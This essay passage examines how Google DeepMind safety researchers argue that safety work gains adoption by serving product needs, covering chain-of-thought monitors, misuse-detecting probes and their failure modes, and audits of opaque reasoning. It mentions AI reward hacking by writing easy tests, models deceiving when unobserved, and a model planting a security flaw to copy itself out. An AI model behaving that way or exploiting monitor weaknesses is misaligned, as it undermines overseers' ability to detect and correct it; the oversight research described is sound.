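# Gaining influence inside AI companies by making safety research useful to the product

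## What do Nanda and Shah argue, and what view of AI companies lies behind it?

AI companies employ safety researchers to study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, but model-building teams do most of the work of training, tuning and running those systems. A safety researcher can therefore invent a good method that never reaches a production model, the version the company serves to its users. Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah work at Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. They argue that a safety team gets its methods used and its advice heard by solving problems the model-building teams already have, with techniques that will also matter for the dangers of more powerful AI.

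Shah heads Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which works on existential risk from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) He has worked on such risks since 2017. Nanda reports to him and leads the mechanistic interpretability team, which studies a model's internal computations to work out why it behaves as it does. Nanda previously worked at Anthropic, a rival company, and took over the team a few months after joining Google DeepMind, when its lead stepped down.

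Nanda and Shah make their argument mainly in two long interviews with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The host, Rob Wiblin, recorded the relevant part of Nanda's interview on 21 July 2025 and published it that September. He recorded Shah's on 4 December 2025, and the podcast directory Play Podcasts lists it under 2 June 2026. Shah stressed that he spoke for himself and not for Google. Their accounts are not independent, because Nanda reports to Shah, and Shah reports to Anca Dragan, a former head of safety who now co-leads part of Gemini's training.

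Nanda's team has acted on the argument. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post written with Nanda and six colleagues, Smith (2025) described the team's move from reverse-engineering whole models to problems it could solve directly and was well placed to solve. In a talk published the same day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) proposed that researchers use proxy tasks to check their progress. Researchers can score these tasks, which stand in for a larger safety goal. Two of those colleagues, Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, have since resigned. In *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Kanchwala (2026) reported Chughtai's warning that AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Working in this way had evidently not persuaded them that the risks were under control.

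### How a model like Gemini reaches its users

Engineers build a production model in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. A post-training team, which Dragan co-leads, then tunes the weights, partly by fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that earns high scores. Other engineers maintain the serving stack, the software that runs the finished model quickly enough to answer the public. Filters outside the model can inspect requests and answers as they pass.

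Nanda told 80,000 Hours that many groups depend on the same serving code, so when one group adds something to it, the others have to check whether the change will break something of theirs. A safety method has to be added at one of these stages, so it has to go through people who have other jobs to do.

### The premises

Neither man lays the argument out as a list. Pieced together from the two interviews, it has four premises:

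1. A large company consists of many decision makers, and it is not an "efficient market" in which somebody has already made every worthwhile change.
2. One set of weights has to satisfy perhaps a hundred interacting constraints, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time.
3. Machine-learning staff tend to fix the problems they have today, while some safety problems need an early start.
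4. A technique that serves a present need gains allies, data, infrastructure and a precedent, and these make it easier to add a later variant that matters more for safety.

The point about the weights is Shah's, and the rest is mostly Nanda's.

Nanda thinks that an organisation of more than about a thousand people does not behave like one mind with one goal, though outsiders tend to picture companies that way. Senior staff delegate decisions, other staff guard particular interests, and a question reaches senior staff only if it is important or people disagree about it. Nanda himself once thought a safety team could achieve little, because somebody would already be working on any safety measure that made money and nobody would allow one that did not. Investors reason similarly that an easy profit in the stock market is unlikely to exist because somebody would already have taken it.

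He now calls this "incredibly wrong". Even in real markets, hedge funds with unusual expertise sometimes find what others have missed, and a safety team has unusual expertise too. More importantly, he argues, markets contain many people whose whole job is to spot inefficiencies, while companies generally employ nobody to look for missed opportunities across the entire firm, least of all in safety. In one modest example, the AGI safety team set up a small engineering group to speed up its own research and found plenty to improve, even inside a mature technology company.

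This refutes the idea that companies are already taking every profitable measure. It is a weaker argument about measures that require the company to give something up. Nanda claims that there are many changes where "no one minds the thing happening" but that don't happen unless a safety team sees to them. That may well be true, but it leaves open what happens when someone objects.

Shah gave 80,000 Hours a more technical reason why so few changes get through. Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of weights, on a single serving stack, that meets roughly a hundred demands by his count, including following instructions, behaving safely, running fast and speaking many languages. A hundred demands make 4,950 pairs, and a change meant to help the model meet one demand can make it worse at another that nobody thought to check. Shah agreed to some extent with Wiblin's suggestion that this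 must also make it hard to respond quickly to a new danger. For quick responses, engineers mostly adjust filters outside the model instead of changing the weights. They can aim these filters at particular prompts, but filters cannot solve everything.

Shah therefore advises people outside an AI company to treat it as apathetic, not hostile. They then have to spell out exactly what the company should change and why the change will not hurt anything else it cares about, rather than look for the leverage they would want against an adversary, such as a veto or a binding promise. Shah also stressed implementation in an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, which covered why knowing how to align a model is not enough when management still has to pick the right methods and apply them properly.

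Shah says that calling companies apathetic is a simplification. He thinks they do care, and notes that DeepMind has funded an AGI safety team since well before he joined, though it didn't have to. He prefers to say that companies "are well motivated but can only do a few things". An outsider with a proposal will see much the same behaviour in either case, but the two descriptions imply different remedies. If companies lack capacity, more engineers and methods that take fewer resources should lead to more safety changes, whereas indifferent companies will use any spare capacity for other features. A funded safety team is evidence of some motivation, but not of how a company ranks safety against speed or cost. Neither description covers a proposal that conflicts with something the company badly wants, such as an early launch, which the company may actively resist.

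The third premise is that many machine-learning researchers, in Nanda's experience, distrust predictions of future trouble and prefer to fix what is visibly broken. He finds this reasonable in many settings. But some safety problems are subtle and slow to fix, so waiting until they are obvious means starting late. This fits an internal survey Shah recalls from Google DeepMind, in which researchers explained what had changed their minds about safety. With perhaps one exception, they named an advance in what models can do; Shah's example was the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Safety staff can work further ahead. Nanda speaks of preparing now for problems that colleagues will find urgent in six or twelve months, and Shah of planning for anything from three months to five years ahead.

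Nanda would bring the two timetables together through safety work that is useful now. His example is a monitor for a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. During reinforcement learning, a model that has to write code may score well by writing tests so easy that its code is sure to pass, which is a form of cheating called reward hacking. A monitor that flags this cheating improves the coding product, so the teams building the model have their own reason to want it. Once it is running, they know what it costs and how often it errs. The safety team can then ask to have it check for sabotage too. Extending an existing monitor is a much smaller request than adding a whole new component, and smaller still if the safety team has already written the code.

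The premise is weakest at the step from the first use to the later one. Allies who wanted better code have no obvious reason to support a search for sabotage, and the method may not work for the new target. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2025, Shah's median guess was that chain-of-thought monitoring would last another four or five years. He and Dragan have since argued, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the company's venue for writing on AGI, that developers must strive to keep the reasoning readable. If they fail, the routine of running a monitor and reviewing its alerts would still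 be worth having, but the monitor would have to read the model's internal activations instead of its text.

Lindsey also reports that the interpretability team at a second company, Anthropic, has moved towards research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, much as Nanda's team did a year earlier. The stated reason is that Anthropic has to explain misbehaviour in its current models and catch it as it happens. This supports choosing near-term problems, but it offers little support for Nanda's account of how companies make decisions.

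### Two conclusions, and a limit

Nanda and Shah draw two conclusions that are easily confused. One is about adoption, meaning the use of a safety technique in training, serving or monitoring a production model. It follows fairly directly from their premises, because a technique that needs few resources and that colleagues already want is more likely to be among the few changes a company adopts.

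The other concerns influence over decisions, such as whether and when to launch a model. For this, useful work must also earn trust, and that trust must change what senior people decide. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the way to earn trust is to become a neutral technical adviser who says when a concern is scaremongering, and is therefore believed when something is actually wrong. He credits Shah with a good deal of this influence. Most safety researchers at the company contribute indirectly, by giving a few senior colleagues the evidence and working code that make a safer option easy to accept. Still, a list of adopted techniques is not evidence of influence over decisions, because a company could run a safety team's monitor on every request and overrule the same team on a launch, where its role is advisory.

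Nanda says safety work need not serve today's models but "will need to eventually be relevant". He wants the field to put part of its effort into work that becomes useful after six months or more, and some into work that takes over five years. He exempts evaluations, the tests of what a model can do or tends to do, because they help in a different way. He objects to research with no path to use at all. These qualifications make his claim hard to dispute but also less useful as guidance, since researchers can promise that almost any programme will be relevant eventually. His sharper advice, to start from a need that the model-building teams have now, is for people who want adoption soon.

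### Would companies do the work anyway?

Wiblin put to Nanda the objection that if a piece of safety work makes the product better, the company has a commercial reason to pay for it, so the safety team might do more good on something nobody else will work on. The objection is serious because the strategy's main attraction, that the work is useful to the product, is also a reason to doubt that the strategy changes anything.

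Nanda answers that companies do react when a problem starts to hurt them, but their staff then work in a hurry, with little time for inventive solutions and little interest in unproven ones. They usually add fine-tuning data that demonstrates the right behaviour. Nanda grants that this often works, but he expects it to fail for deception, presumably because such data can correct only the behaviour that people observe. A model that behaves well whenever it expects scrutiny could give all the right answers in training and still deceive people elsewhere. He wants other tools, such as chain-of-thought monitoring and evaluations that use interpretability, to be realistic options before anybody needs them urgently.

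This answer holds when a sound remedy takes longer to develop than the company will have once the problem is commercially visible, and when the quick remedy fails or merely hides the problem. Deception plausibly meets both conditions, but hallucinations, which are confident false statements by models, do not. Customers have complained about hallucinations for years, and the model-building teams have had both the motive and the time to work on them properly, so a safety researcher who joins in only adds labor to work already under way. A company would solve some other problems well but late, and early work on those prevents whatever harm the delay would have done.

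Shah told 80,000 Hours that outside researchers for a while treated successful jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, as proof that companies could not align their models. He said Google DeepMind had not tried to stop jailbreaks at that point, because it saw no misuse worth worrying about at that level of capability. It began to try once the models were strong enough for misuse to be serious. The company therefore acted of its own accord when it saw the need, as the objection predicts. This is only a partial test, because Shah did not say whether the late start made the defences shallower, as Nanda would predict. Nanda cited no particular incident to support his answer. He relied on his judgement of how colleagues behave under a deadline, which is well informed but comes from one person at one company.

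The objection also bears on which needs a safety team should pick. An acute commercial need attracts allies fastest, but the company is also most likely to meet it without the team's help. Better targets are problems that colleagues already want to solve but would fix in a way that won't work for stronger models. Nanda thinks a company's own risk rules can create such targets early. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists dangerous capabilities in advance and calls for mitigations once a model reaches a set threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the framework's early warning for offensive cyber skills, and by Nanda's account this brought a lot of energy to work on mitigations before the model was actually dangerous. He calls such episodes "managed crises". The framework now also covers deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Research on this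 problem, the one he least trusts fine-tuning to solve, therefore no longer has to wait for an incident to attract interest.

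## How does a safety technique get into a production model?

Within Nanda's team, Arthur Conmy runs an applied group that builds interpretability tools for the models Google serves to its customers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the people who decide what goes into a production model care about four things in a safety technique:

1. effectiveness, or whether it solves a problem that matters to them;
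2. side effects, or the damage it does to the model's performance elsewhere;
3. running cost, or how much more the company has to spend to serve the model;
4. implementation cost, or the work of installing it and the number of teams that have to agree.

Research papers mostly focus on effectiveness, and Nanda thinks academics often overlook side effects. For example, a monitor that blocks requests for help with cybercrime must almost never block ordinary requests, but papers often don't test for this. Running costs range from almost nothing for some extra fine-tuning data to a great deal for a large language model that examines every request.

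Implementation effort is the hardest to see from outside, and Nanda explained it with an imaginary product. Anthropic once made a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, by strengthening one concept in its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Suppose Google wanted a "Golden Rule Gemini", with the concept of being ethical strengthened in the same way. This would add very little arithmetic, but somebody would have to change the middle of serving code that engineers have optimised to run one particular series of matrix multiplications very fast. The other teams that share the code would also have to check the change. A classifier that reads only the model's output text needs none of this, and Nanda says it generally meets less resistance.

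A technique can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Golden Rule Gemini would be cheap to run but hard to install, while a language model that checks every answer is fairly easy to install but expensive to run. Fine-tuning data is easy to install and cheap to run, but it changes the weights, and Shah says the company sometimes has to drop a new dataset because of its side effects.

Shah told 80,000 Hours that datasets, metrics, evaluations and monitors are relatively easy to adopt. A dataset can be added to training that the post-training team is already doing. An evaluation measures the model without changing it. A monitor can run while the model is answering and alert a few staff. A new architecture needs the agreement of the pretraining team, the serving team and, as Nanda put it, "basically everyone". It is also much harder to undo, because a company can't switch off the design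 of a trained model as it could a bad monitor. Shah gave an intermediate example, a method that combines readings from inside the model with changes to the software around it. He would expect this to be much harder to adopt than a plain monitor because it involves so many teams.

### Shah's advice to outside researchers

Many people who hope an AI company will use their research never ask anyone there whether it would. Shah thinks asking before putting in much time is probably the best single thing they can do. He gets too much email to be the right person to ask, and Nanda recommends writing to someone who recently joined a safety team. Nanda also suggests that outsiders produce evidence good enough for the company's safety team to spend time on the rest of the work, including winning over the model-building teams. The safety team is better placed to do this because it can work with the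 models directly and knows which evaluations its colleagues trust, some of which are not public.

The company also has to care about the problem. When Google DeepMind was not yet trying to fix jailbreaks, it probably would not have used even a good defence offered by an outsider. By December 2025, Shah was promising that the company would "definitely use" research on such defences. His advice is explicitly for people who want a company to use their work more or less immediately. That qualification is needed because someone who ignored the company's priorities and worked on jailbreak defences early would have had one ready when the company wanted it.

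Shah wants outsiders to bring either a solution or a way of measuring something. He thinks research that only deepens the understanding of a phenomenon is worth doing, but a busy team is unlikely to act on it. The outside work he has found most useful roughly fits this rule. It came from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Google DeepMind already intended to monitor its models, and Redwood's work gave it a way to evaluate how well the monitoring works and a distinction between models that developers can trust and models they can't.

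Anyone who proposes a solution should also measure how much computation and latency (the time a user waits) it adds. Shah thinks a method is probably a non-starter if it does a lot of extra processing after the model answers and before the user sees the answer. He would find a dataset fairly compelling if it improved one metric by a decent amount without harming three others that it seemed likely to harm.

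His last piece of advice is to use the simplest method that works. Academic journals and conferences reward novelty, so researchers tend to leave the standard method poorly tuned, usually unintentionally, and then report that their own more elaborate method beats it. A company that adopted the elaborate method would be adding complexity to get an improvement that tuning the standard method might have delivered.

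Shah has also moved towards hiring engineers who will do the obvious thing and see it through. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) write that the team is focusing more on "landing things in production".

### A cheap detector for cyber-attack requests

The best-documented safety technique to reach a production model is a set of probes that detect when a user is asking Gemini for help with a cyber-attack. Seven Google DeepMind researchers, including Conmy, Nanda and Shah, published the underlying research in January 2026 and reported that it had informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

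The obvious way to catch such requests is to have a second language model judge each one. This works fairly well, but the company has to pay for the second model to read everything users send, and a single request to Gemini can be up to about a million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one).

A probe avoids most of that expense because it reuses work that Gemini has already done. To answer a request at all, Gemini computes activations for every token. The researchers took these from a layer halfway through the network and trained a small classifier on them, with 3,175 labelled examples, to tell attacks from harmless requests. In the standard design, an attention probe, the classifier computes two numbers for each token: a score s, for how much the token should count, and a value v, for how strongly it points to an attack. It then takes a weighted average over the whole request:

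output = Σ exp(s) · v ÷ Σ exp(s)

If the output exceeds a threshold, the probe flags the request. (A real probe adds up several such averages, which it learns separately.)

The weighted average can dilute the signal of an attack when a request is very long. In an invented example, 100 tokens describe an attack, and each scores 5 points higher than the harmless tokens around it. Since exp(5) is about 148, each attack token counts as much as 148 harmless ones. The attack makes up 94% of the average among 1,000 harmless tokens, but only 1.6% among 900,000, where it barely changes the output. In the researchers' tests, an attention probe trained only on short examples missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of very long ones.

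Training on long examples fixes this, but it raised the cost of training 22-fold because the activations for a million tokens take up so much memory. The researchers instead changed the probe's design so that it computes the weighted average within each run of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest result. No amount of harmless code around an attack can lower that maximum.

Taking a maximum risks false alarms, because a longer request offers more chances for a harmless passage to look suspicious. One design that used maxima throughout caught every long attack in the tests but also flagged 82% of the long harmless requests. Averaging over ten tokens first makes a single odd token less likely to trigger a flag. The researchers also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After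 about 2,500 attempts, it had also come up with using maxima, and its best design did about as well as the human one.

### How the researchers tested it

The team assembled nine test sets to see how the probe would behave on the kinds of input a production model receives, which differ from the probe's training examples. Four sets contained harmless requests. One had ordinary short requests, and another had ordinary requests that the team had padded with code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The other two had single questions and whole conversations about computer security that sound alarming, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. The remaining five sets contained attacks, including short ones, very long ones, ones that emerge over a conversation, and disguised ones. The table gives error rates on five of the nine sets and the overall error across all nine.

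| Test set | Attention probe | New probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests, wrongly flagged | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks, missed | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

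The new probe is nearly as effective as Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job. It also fixes the worst failure of the earlier design. Determined attackers remain a problem for every detector the team tested.

Shah's warning about baselines applies to his own team's work. On a separate collection of public datasets, the team's simplest probe scored 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while earlier researchers had got 0.94 from a similarly simple method. The team attributed the gap to using training settings tuned for larger probes. Their comparisons with simple probes therefore probably overstate the new design's advantage. The comparison with Flash looks fairer, because they tried eight more prompts for the language models and none reduced both kinds of error relative to the original.

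### Why false positives weighed most

The overall error in the table is a weighted average that counts false positives on ordinary requests most heavily, because those matter most in production. The researchers gave them a weight of 50, compared with 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on the alarming-sounding security questions.

Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make a detector impractical. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1% will flag 90 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. If the company blocks every flagged request, it turns away thousands of legitimate users a day. If it sends the flags to human reviewers, they will spend nearly all their time reviewing harmless requests. Cutting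 the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduces the harmless flags to about 1,000, which helps far more than catching the last ten attacks would.

False positives are also the main side effect a probe can have. A probe reads the activations without altering them, so it can't make Gemini worse at French or at following instructions. Shah's description of a hundred constraints interacting on one set of weights mostly doesn't apply to probes.

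The team could trade missed attacks for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the threshold. At first they gave missed attacks a weight of 1. The new probe then wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary short requests but missed 17% of short attacks, about twice as many as in the table. They judged this miss rate too high and raised the weight to 5. Experiments could not have determined the right weight, because it depends on how much inconvenience to users the company will accept for each attack it stops.

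### What it costs to run

A probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model classifier, but the researchers got their best results by combining the two. Their system allows requests that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to Flash, the language model. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost.

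Suppose it costs 1 unit for Flash to judge a request. The probe examines every request at 0.0001 units each and passes a share d to Flash, so the average cost is about d + 0.0001. If d is 2%, the average is 0.0201, or roughly 1/50 of the cost of sending every request to Flash. Nearly all of that is spent on Flash, so a cheaper probe would save almost nothing, while a probe that was less often unsure would save a lot. The researchers put d at about 3% in one place and 8% in another, which by this formula would mean 1/33 or 1/12 of the cost. Request length may explain the difference. Flash costs more the more it has to read, and some test requests were about a hundred times longer than others, so the share of requests passed on need not equal the share of the cost.

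A probe that classifies most requests and passes the rest to Flash can be more accurate than Flash alone. The two make different mistakes, and where the probe is confident, it is sometimes right when Flash is wrong. Past a certain point, passing on more requests made the results worse. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because the margins of error for most of these combinations overlap. The combinations clearly cost less than Flash alone, and on a service with Gemini's traffic, that saving is probably the stronger argument for adoption.

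### What it took to install, and who wanted it

The evidence is weakest on how much work implementation takes. A probe has to access activations inside the serving code, so by Nanda's reasoning it should be harder to install than a classifier that reads only text, but easier than Golden Rule Gemini, which would also change the activations. The researchers didn't publish how much labour was involved. They thanked a separate Google group, the Gemini Introspection workstream, for adding the probes to production, and named fifteen people who had worked on it. That is twice as many people as wrote the paper, which fits Shah's remark that his team finds it harder to implement ideas than to have them.

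The probes also started with an unusual advantage on the first criterion, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's early warning for cyber skills had already made people at Google want the problem solved. The company had commercial reasons to keep criminals from using its product and to avoid paying for a second language model on every request. Researchers at Anthropic were developing similar probes against misuse around the same time, which suggests the demand did not depend on one persuasive safety team.

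So the case is good evidence that an interpretability technique can meet all four criteria when the company wants what it does, but not that a technique without that demand can. A probe for deception by Gemini itself, rather than misuse by its users, could run on much the same infrastructure, and Nanda hopes early adoption will make small additions like this possible. But the probe would need labelled examples of real deception, which are much harder to get than examples of hacking requests, and a false-positive rate low enough for colleagues with no pressing need for it to tolerate.

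## Has being useful given safety teams influence over decisions?

Google DeepMind's safety researchers cannot stop a launch. The most common question from the 80,000 Hours audience before Shah's December 2025 interview was whether his team had a veto over training or deploying a future AGI. He answered that its role is advisory. If Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, disagrees with the team, Pichai's decision stands. The team can therefore influence decisions only by persuading the people who make them.

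When Shah has a serious concern about a launch, he takes it to Dragan. If she agrees, she raises it one level higher and recommends against the launch. Dragan moved from head of safety to co-lead of Gemini's post-training, so Shah has a manager who knows his field and has a large say in how Google builds the model. However, the first person to judge his objection now also shares responsibility for getting the model finished. Shah described this route in general terms and gave no example of a launch it had stopped.

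He objected to the question because it treats the safety team and the company as adversaries. He sees his job as giving decision makers the right information. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, similarly write that everyone wants AI to be safe and that the difficulties often lie in factual disagreements and execution. That is plausible when the question is whether a detector works. But more evidence will not resolve a disagreement between people who accept the same facts and differ over how long a delay is justified by a small risk.

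### Advisers, and the people who supply them

Becoming the kind of neutral adviser Nanda recommends takes a lot of time away from research. He told 80,000 Hours that these advisers have to find out who makes the key decisions and build a reputation for competence. They also have to resist a belief he sometimes sees in the safety community, that nobody will listen unless the community presents everything as dangerous.

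Restraint makes an adviser's objections more informative. If one launch in 20 has a serious problem, an adviser who objects to all 20 is right 5% of the time, and managers learn nothing from the next objection. Objecting only to the bad launch and one harmless launch would make the adviser right half the time.

The same arithmetic works against advisers who warn about rare disasters. If a model has a 5% chance of causing one, advising a delay may well be correct, but in 19 out of 20 such cases nothing would have gone wrong without the delay. Managers would see many apparent false alarms, even if the adviser had been right to speak up every time. An adviser who wants to protect their reputation therefore has a reason to stay quiet about these risks, and Nanda's advice does not remove it.

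The indirect route, in which other researchers give those advisers evidence and working code, helps get safety measures adopted more than it helps influence decisions. A researcher can write a monitor in advance, but can only supply evidence for postponing a launch.

### Risk frameworks as "managed crises"

Organisations often change course only after something has gone wrong. Nanda's "managed crises" are meant to create the same urgency without the harm. Under the Frontier Safety Framework, staff agree in advance how to test for dangerous capabilities and what protections the company should have if it finds them. They also set an early warning below the dangerous level, so the company has time to prepare.

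Nanda's example is the early warning that Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered for cyber-attack skills. Shah and Farquhar write that starting on mitigations early was particularly useful for getting the misuse probes into production, because probes touch many parts of Google's infrastructure. This is the clearest published example of a safety team's work affecting what the company did later.

It is less clear that being useful to the product earned the team that influence. Shah's team did much of the work on the framework around the time of its first version, which was still new in August 2024. Shah and Farquhar say the team's alignment researchers had until recently avoided working on Gemini's current priorities, because doing so took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The framework came before the shift to production work and contributed to it.

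Managed crises also depend on the company respecting its own thresholds, and Shah thinks a company that wants to escape a published commitment will manage to. He pointed to Anthropic, which used the word "commit" freely in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a similar set of rules, and later softened the language. He thought the change was right, because the best safety measures change as research advances. Google never used the word in its first framework. Critics called the framework weak for that reason, but Shah considers it a more accurate account of what Google would do. On this view, a threshold can focus managers' attention, but it works only if they still endorse the plan when the time comes.

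### What the team says it has changed

Shah and Farquhar's July 2026 summary covers nearly two years of work. It includes both changes the team reports as fact and effects the team believes it had. The table separates the two, but every entry is the team's own account.

| Change | Where | How the team puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Probes that detect misuse | Gemini | Fact |
| Monitors on AI agents that Google uses internally | Google's own systems | Fact |
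| A section on misalignment, and clearer expectations for mitigations | Frontier Safety Framework | Fact |
| Awareness of severe risks, and an early start on mitigations | Google's priorities | "We believe" |
| More respect for chain of thought as a safety tool | The wider field | "Our impression" |
| A shift towards pragmatic interpretability | Researchers elsewhere | "We believe" |

The team built the monitors with Google's security staff to watch for harmful behaviour by the company's own AI agents. This does less for paying customers than blocking criminals does, but it could lead to influence over decisions. Shah told 80,000 Hours that if a monitor caught a model really trying to plant a security flaw so that it could later copy itself out of the company, this would greatly change his mind and the minds of many other decision-makers. Neither he nor Farquhar reports that a monitor has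 caught this.

The claim about chain of thought is broader. When the team began this work, it kept hearing that a model's written reasoning often didn't reflect how the model had reached its answer, and was therefore useless. The team replied that this happens mostly on easy tasks, and that on hard ones a model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so they give a monitor useful information. Researchers from several organisations made this argument in a joint position paper, and the summary describes a "tentative industry consensus" that chain of thought is worth preserving. The credit given to Google DeepMind for this consensus rests on the team's impression. The consensus also hasn't kept reasoning equally readable everywhere, as Lindsey's report on GPT-6 Astra shows.

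The hiring post makes a stronger claim, that the team's work makes Google's safety standard higher than it would otherwise be. It also mentions "significant leadership support" and predicts that the team will put more of its effort into applying research. Farquhar and Shah were writing to attract applicants, and they give no example of a decision that the team's work changed. They acknowledge that the team's usual focus on future systems probably made it late to some valuable work on present ones.

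### An audit of a new kind of model

One project in the summary came close to a real choice between product and safety. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced *DiffusionGemma*, an experimental open model that produces text up to four times faster than usual on graphics processors. Most language models write one token after another, but DiffusionGemma fills a block of text with random tokens and then repeatedly revises the whole block. It carries lists of numbers as well as words from one revision to the next, so it could do some of its reasoning in a form a monitor cannot read.

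In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured opaque serial depth, which is roughly the longest chain of calculations a model can perform one after another without passing through anything a person can read. Their upper estimate was 21,235 for the comparable Gemma 4 model. For DiffusionGemma it was 608,016, or 28.6 times as much, assuming nobody can interpret the numbers passed between revisions.

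The researchers then tested that assumption by keeping only the information about tokens the model had given a probability of at least 3% and flattening the rest. The model did as well as before on coding, mathematics and science tests. Most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text or close to it, so a person could read them. Counting them as readable cut the depth to 23,571, about 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Monitors also got about as much useful information from one model's reasoning as from the other's.

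This result concerns DiffusionGemma, not Gemini, so it isn't an example of adoption in the production model. The researchers hope developers will reuse the methods on future designs. The project does show cooperation with a model-building team, since Brendan O'Donoghue, who co-wrote the launch announcement, also advised on the audit. But because the model passed, the audit doesn't show whether the safety team could influence a decision. If the depth had stayed at 28.6 times, Google would have had to weigh a fourfold gain in speed against a loss of oversight.

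Shah has said that a company could adopt an internal limit on opaque serial depth, though he would prefer an industry-wide standard. Adopting such a limit would be much better evidence of influence than the audit, because it would use the measurement to restrict which models the company builds.

### What moves colleagues, and what limits the team

Shah recalls an internal survey in which Google DeepMind's researchers almost always credited advances in capabilities with changing their minds about safety. If safety research were persuading them, more should have named a safety finding.

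The survey is limited evidence. Shah gave no figures or dates, the respondents were researchers and not the executives who approve launches, and researchers can change their minds without the company changing its decisions. A colleague alarmed by a new model may also turn to the safety team for help, which would give the team more influence without it having caused the alarm. Still, the answers suggest that the team rarely causes colleagues' concern and mostly responds to it.

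Launch schedules limit safety teams' influence more firmly. Companies want to release a finished model as soon as they can, so there is pressure to finish any pre-release test quickly. Shah said his team can push back and ask for more time, but "it's not an infinite amount". He thinks this matters little for dangerous capabilities because models improve fairly smoothly, so if the thresholds include a safety margin, a test of the previous model or a test from a month ago is good enough. This argument holds only if the margin is larger than the improvement between tests.

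He makes an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, which small changes in post-training can greatly alter. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind checks before any launch whether a model will, for example, help write suicide notes or incite violence, and that sufficiently bad results would stop the launch. But these tests cover present harms that would also embarrass the company, so a refusal to launch over them would be weak evidence of how much weight the company gives to advice on more speculative dangers.

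### Barnes's doubt and Nanda's reply

Beth Barnes works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and used to work at OpenAI. In 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that people who join AI companies to shift opinion there have a poor record. A few have done well, but many have given up and left. She finds it odd when introverted technical people plan to steer a company and then spend eight hours a day coding. She recalled that many colleagues at OpenAI, if asked the right questions, would put the chance that their work would lead to human extinction at 10% or 20%, but "it just wasn't really connecting". If she is right, people can agree on the facts without changing what they do, which is a problem for a team that sees its role mainly as supplying facts.

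Barnes did think it made sense to work inside a company for people who are talented at internal politics, who would be putting safety measures into production, or who have the courage to blow the whistle on serious misconduct. Putting safety measures into production is much of what Nanda and Shah recommend, so her doubt applies mainly to whether safety teams influence decisions, and very little to whether companies adopt their work.

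Nanda granted that her view, as Wiblin summarised it, had some truth. He said that merely joining a company because one cares about safety is probably better than nothing, but that having a plan is much better. Coders, he argued, don't need to influence decisions themselves if their work strengthens the few senior people who can. This answers the objection about skills but leaves open how often those senior people prevail. On that question, Nanda offered his opinion that Shah, his own manager, is "very influential".

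### Checking the claim from outside

Outsiders cannot easily test that opinion. They see which models Google launches, but not what the safety team recommended. Published safety reports also leave out some evidence. The one for Gemini 3 Pro relied partly on a cyber test but gave no scores for it. Shah said the test was still being built but was sound enough to show that the model hadn't reached the dangerous threshold. He regards such a report as a formal statement that the company has judged the model safe, and doesn't expect readers to be able to check the work from it.

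He proposes giving third-party auditors enough access to examine a company's practices in detail and publish their findings, probably with some parts removed. The auditors could see individual test questions and how the company graded the answers, and they would not share the biases of its staff. He is less sure this is achievable in the current political climate.

Barnes said that, as of 2025, METR had tested models for AI companies only under confidentiality agreements and without formal permission to alert anyone if it found something worrying. She didn't consider any of this meaningful oversight. METR wanted, among other terms, the right to disclose when a company had rejected one of its recommendations. Barnes thought the main obstacle was the effort and senior attention required, more than secrecy, and she admitted that METR had not yet pushed hard. Claims like Nanda's would be checkable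 if an auditor could see a record of the internal safety team's advice and whether the company followed it.

### When safety advice costs the product something

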